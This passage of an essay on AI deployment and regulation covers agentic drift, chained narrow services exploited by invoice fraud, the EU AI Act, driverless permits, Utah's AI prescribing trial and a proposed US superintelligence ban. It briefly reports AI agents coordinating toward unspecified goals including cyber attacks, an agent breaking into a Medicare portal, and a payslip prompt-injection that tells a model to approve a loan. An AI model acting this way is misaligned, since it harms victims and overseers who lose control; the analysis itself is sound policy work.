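*Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of all the resources that person has. The most powerful of these may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can recommend this without any wish for power, because it is good advice.

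Drexler answers that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A trading firm may need software that trades in microseconds, but it gains much less from software that decides in a few seconds what business the firm should be in. He also sees human oversight as valuable in itself, because people have to say what they want from a design. If he is right, software will take over many fast, bounded actions while people keep choosing the aims.

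### What companies have built

Products have so far developed much as Gwern predicted. Karnofsky's example, software that recommends a route, now competes with software that drives the passenger there. Chatbots that used to suggest emails have become personal agents that send them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that the leading companies are making their systems more agent-like because it makes business sense and users want it.

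LawZero is a useful test because its founders want to avoid agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany offered it up to $300 million more in September 2026. A design that loses out commercially may therefore still attract public money. But LawZero says it is now researching how to extend its predictor to agents. Separate software would take the actions and the predictor would check them, so this doesn't mean LawZero has abandoned its safety argument. But it suggests that even a group founded to build a non-agent expects people to want AI that can act.

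Drexler's answer has held up better on who sets the aims. Waymo's software decides when to change lanes, while people at the company and in government decide whether it may use a freeway. Purely advisory software also remains in use where mistakes have serious consequences or the law requires a person to decide. Hospitals use risk scores, for example, and clinicians review the WISeR software's recommendations.

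He was less accurate about how companies would build the services. He expected broad abilities to come from combining many focused systems, but developers now often take one general model and give it a different job in each product. These products can look like separate services even though they rely mostly on the same model and share its faults.

Designs in the middle seem to move toward the broad agent over time. A company that starts with an adviser has a continuing reason to let it act, and each small extension may be sensible by itself. The company may study the adviser carefully but never study the agent it gradually becomes. It could guard against this by treating every new permission as a new deployment, with its own tests, even when the model stays the same.

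### Narrow services joined together

Suppose a company buys four services, each of which does one small job and has passed its tests. The first reads incoming email and extracts changes to suppliers' details. The second updates the supplier records, the third pays invoices that match an order, and the fourth sends each supplier a receipt.

The company can lose money to fraud even when every service meets its specification. Suppose a fraudster who knows of a genuine unpaid invoice writes to the company under the supplier's name and gives a new bank account and email address. The first service extracts these details correctly, and the second records them. The third matches the invoice to an order and pays £40,000 into the account on file, which is now the fraudster's. The last sends the receipt to the fraudster, so the real supplier hears nothing.

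Together, the four services let a stranger's email move the company's money, which none of them could do alone. Combining them broadened their effects without giving them a broader goal. Drexler argues that a system of many agents need not behave like a single agent that maximises something, and this system does not. But the company lost as much money as it would have if an agent had planned the theft.

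None of the sellers could easily have foreseen this. The maker of the email reader didn't know anyone would connect it to supplier records, and the maker of the payment service reasonably assumed those records were right. Only the company that connected the tools could see the whole chain. It could have found the fault by sending itself a false change of address before connecting the payment service. It could then have fixed the fault by calling suppliers on their old numbers to confirm new bank details.

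Larger collections are harder to test. With ten services, there are 720 ways to run three different ones in a row, and a company would probably test only the chains it intended to use. If services can choose one another while they work, or develop new ones as Drexler expects, no one has a complete list of chains beforehand. Bengio and colleagues offer a safety proof for their predictor, but they leave open whether it holds when several predictors interact.

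Joined agents may also coordinate in harmful ways, which is worse than passing along each other's mistakes. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that agents in the incidents of 2026 "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified", including cyber attacks. A company that joins services can reduce both dangers by deciding which services may pass instructions to each other, and by requiring a person's approval for any chain that starts with a stranger's message and ends with a payment.

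## What the law asks a deployer to know beforehand

A company that joins four services can send itself a false change of address and see within an hour what happens. It can't run a similar test to learn what its software will do to an industry or a city once thousands of others use it too. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars call it the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

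The second half of the dilemma is milder for software than for motorways, since Waymo can update all its cars in two weeks. But a system's effects may persist after the software is changed, as they apparently did for the X users who kept following activists after leaving the ranked feed. If a city closed bus routes because robotaxis were cheap, updating the robotaxis' software would not restore the routes.

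Some laws require companies to assess a system before they sell or use it, and the EU's AI Act relies mainly on this approach. Other laws let companies release a system in small steps. A bill in the US Congress would ban systems with certain abilities.

### Mortgage software under the EU AI Act

The Act's main duties for particular uses apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*. This is the use, including the setting and conditions, that the provider (usually the company that made the system) describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

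Suppose a vendor sells a European bank a program like the mortgage screener that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined, which only scores applicants. The EU AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that perform only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents by type, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people. The screener profiles applicants by assessing their finances, so it is high-risk however narrow it is.

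The vendor must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when a bank uses the screener as intended. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a bank using the scores to choose tenants. It must then reduce these risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep looking for new ones after the sale. These duties fall far short of a full value specification, because they cover only a few protected interests and only the harms that a competent company could have expected.

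Discrimination through applicants' old addresses is foreseeable by now. The vendor might look for it by comparing approvals across ethnic groups. But a bank that hides ethnicity from its software may not have recorded applicants' ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments passed this summer widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias.

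The bank is the *deployer*, and the Act gives it a separate duty. Before first using the screener, it must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do this for most high-risk systems, and so must any company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank has to describe:

- how it will use the screener in its lending
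- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the screener is likely to affect
- what specific harms those groups might suffer
- how staff will oversee the screener
- what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The bank sends the result of its assessment to a regulator but does not need the regulator's approval. The quality of the assessment therefore depends heavily on the bank, which wants to use the product.

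These duties address omitted harms fairly well but aggregate effects poorly. An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can normally try another, but if ten banks buy the same screener, all ten may refuse her for the same bad reason. Each bank could complete its assessment honestly without mentioning this risk, because each assesses only its own use of the screener.

### A general model in the same job

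Instead of buying a screener, the bank could license a general language model, give it each applicant's documents, and instruct it to recommend approval or refusal. This use is still high-risk, but the duties fall on different companies.

The model's developer has duties that aren't specific to mortgages. It has to document the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, including by deliberate attack, reduce risks to society as a whole, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

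Because the bank gave the model its high-risk purpose, the Act treats the bank as the provider of the resulting system. The bank has the vendor's duties as well as its own, although it knows far less about the model than a vendor knows about a screener it built. If the bank adapts a finished assistant whose maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the maker does not have to hand over its documentation.

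The bank also faces more foreseeable risks. An applicant could hide a sentence in a payslip that instructs the model to approve the loan. A new version of the model could suddenly change the recommendations, much as a Waymo software release changed how its cars treated school buses. Fine-tuning the model on past decisions could alter its behaviour on other subjects. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would use far less, so the bank would have to find any changes in behaviour through its own risk management.

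The Act regulates the use by its purpose and the model by its abilities, and relies on information passing between the two companies, so it doesn't choose whether to class this deployment with Deep Blue or with general systems. Its definition of systemic risk, which covers harms that can spread at scale, comes closest to covering aggregate effects. But the definition applies only to the most capable models, and ten banks could share a bad screener that isn't one of them.

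### Which duties apply now

The bank does not yet have to do most of this. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU passed the AI Omnibus amendments, which postponed them. The new start date for stand-alone systems such as the screener is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

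| Duty | Who has it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as social scoring | Everyone | In force since February 2025 |
| Document general-purpose models and inform companies that build on them | Model developers | In force since August 2025 |
| Mark AI-generated content | Providers | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Manage the risks of a stand-alone high-risk system | Providers | Starts 2 December 2027 |
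| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Some deployers | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Manage the risks of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Providers | Starts 2 August 2028 |

According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the amendments also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and the bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

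Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This is a fair reason, since "reasonably foreseeable" is hard to apply without agreement on what a competent company checks. But companies are deploying such systems in the meantime. A private bank that adopts a screener before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk duties only if the screener's design later changes significantly. Data protection and discrimination law already apply, though they were not written for this purpose.

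For now, the Act requires more knowledge from the company that makes a general model than from the bank that uses it to judge people.

### Driverless permits

The AI Act mostly leaves cars to older laws on vehicle approval. In the United States, the federal government doesn't approve driving software before companies put it on the road, but California requires a series of permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test with a trained driver at the wheel, then with nobody on board to take over, and finally lets it deploy the cars for public use. The state's utilities commission separately licenses passenger services.

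To get the last permit, a company has to describe the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars can drive themselves, and certify that they will do so only in those conditions, which makes this operating domain a legal limit. The company also has to supply test results, but it does not have to predict how its fleet will affect traffic or public transport.

The sequence can miss problems, as it did with Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Cruise to run a paid service throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. It then pulled over, as its designers intended after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

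Pulling over after a crash is a good rule, except when someone is under the car. Millions of miles of driving had not exposed the harm this rule overlooked, because only an extremely unusual crash would cause it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the cars' safety, but it left the permit for testing with a driver in place. In November 2026 the DMV used the same power more narrowly when it barred Waymo from freeways. Staged permission requires less foresight from the regulator at the start, but the regulator must be willing to withdraw permission later.

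### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without an appointment. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and upload photographs of their faces. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service is for adults, excludes severe acne and covers only topical treatments. The software can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

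*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The software then prescribes by itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards. From about the 500th patient, they review only a weekly sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it nearer the 600th.

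The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), temporarily relaxes certain state rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal. Nolla must have a plan to monitor and reduce "both identified and potential risks", and its terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The liability clause is useful because it gives Nolla a reason to look for harms that no one has listed. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and any outcomes it has observed.

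The formula that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used for simulated driving can also be used to calculate how rare a harm such a trial can detect. If a harm affects a fraction $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ patients is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The last column of the table shows how many patients would be harmed at each rate if the service later grew to 100,000 patients.

| Rate of harm | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients | Expected cases among 100,000 |
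|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10 |

A harm must affect about $3/n$ of patients or more to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once among the first $n$. That threshold is 3 per cent for 100 patients, 0.6 per cent (one in 167) for 500, and 0.5 per cent (one in 200) for 600.

Even these figures assume that a physician would recognise the harm and know the treatment caused it. Many acne creams irritate the skin anyway. If irritation normally affects 10 per cent of patients and the software's choices raise this to 12 per cent, the physicians would see about 60 cases among 500 patients instead of 50. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

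Fadul says Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96 per cent of the software's recommendations. A test that large could reveal much rarer mistakes in choosing a treatment. But the clinicians' agreement doesn't show how a patient's skin will react weeks later, and they may share some of the software's errors.

The trial is probably adequate for this job, because the treatments are mild, patients check in every week, and those who don't improve are referred to a clinician. The short list improves safety more than the 500 reviews do, because it rules out the most dangerous prescriptions, even those the software would rarely have chosen.

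A trial of this size cannot detect aggregate effects. If the list includes antibiotic creams, for example, wide use could make skin bacteria more resistant, even if every prescription was reasonable. A few hundred patients would not produce a measurable change. Someone would have to raise the question beforehand, which dermatologists could do from what they already know about antibiotics.

An earlier Utah pilot lets the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10 per cent. By the same $3/n$ rule, it would take about 30,000 renewals to collect a sample large enough to catch a mistake that occurs once in 1,000, and about 30 patients would have experienced the mistake by then.

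Success also creates pressure to expand. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", where approval of one medical use soon leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone had planned. Fadul already hopes to offer the acne service from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. A urinary tract infection that spreads to the kidneys is far more dangerous than acne, so 500 good acne prescriptions would be little help in deciding whether to take that step. Utah's contract requires a signed amendment for any change to the proposal, which gives the state a chance to ask for new evidence.

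Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the software is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed federal review before the trial.

### A ban on abilities

Purpose-based assessment and staged release both start from a particular use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, instead starts from what a system can do. Congress has not passed the bill.

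*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. Under those rules, companies would submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

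The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they cite incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems. They say that all three companies had promised to stop or delay their work if the technology outran their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance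 for risk.

Collingridge's dilemma also supports the sponsors' case. Trying something on a small scale and correcting it works only if people can still correct it after the first serious failure. If a system could help someone start a pandemic, a regulator can't wait for the first 500 cases to measure that risk.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. The sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. The objection seems right. The sponsors might reply that they do want to stop the most advanced systems, and Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. But a definition based on what "could lead to" superintelligence gives a company little help in telling which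 systems could get it prosecuted.

The bill would affect narrow deployments through the general models they run on. Software that can only drive a car or score mortgage applications would presumably remain legal. But a parcel company whose chatbot runs on a leading general model could break the law even if the chatbot only discusses parcels, because the bill bans possessing and deploying such a system as well as developing it. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. The company would therefore have to know whether the model can speed up AI research, an ability that is irrelevant to delivering parcels and that the company could hardly test.

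Other critics accept part of the proposal. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, even for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) rejects the ban because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. In November, Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against AI systems that design and build better ones. That bill would cover fewer deployments, but Congress would still have to define this ability precisely.

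### Assessing first or releasing in stages

Prior assessment is better at finding omitted harms that are hard to see in a single case but show up in existing data. The maker of the hospital risk score could have found its fault this way, whereas a pilot with 500 patients might have looked like a success. Staged release is better at finding harms that nobody has imagined, if they are common enough to appear while the trial is small. Neither method would reliably have found the fault in Cruise's cars. An engineer might have thought of a person being trapped under a car, but a whole team could easily have missed the possibility.

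Early stages of deployment are nearly useless for detecting aggregate effects, because they are deliberately kept small and these effects depend on scale. Cheap studies can help, as the experiment with free chauffeurs did for self-driving cars. Later stages can also help if the regulator makes growth depend on the right measurement. For example, California could allow Waymo more cars only once the share of empty miles had fallen below 40 per cent. Someone would first have to add this condition to the state's permits, which are designed to test whether the cars drive safely.

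Off-task effects depend on the model and its access, and they can occur before release. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal ran on a model that OpenAI had kept for internal use. A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not have covered it. The proposed American ban covers internal use as well, which is an advantage over most product law. A narrower rule could also cover internal use without banning the model, by requiring developers to keep agents off the live internet during training or to report break-ins within days.

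Delay can also cause harm, and for driverless cars we can estimate how much. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, or 52 million in six months. At the rates in the insurers' study, they would have about 67 crashes over that distance, compared with 211 for human drivers. Keeping the whole fleet off the road for six months to study its effect on traffic could mean about 145 more crashes. If the cars drive nearly half of those miles without passengers, and people would not otherwise have driven them, the figure falls to about 43.

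A regulator could avoid most of this harm by letting the existing cars keep running and delaying only the expansion until the study is finished. Waiting does much less harm in the case of acne cream, since patients can still see a doctor, though some will wait weeks for an appointment or go without one. A bank that delays a mortgage screener loses some savings while it completes its assessment, but applicants lose little as long as its staff can still read their applications.
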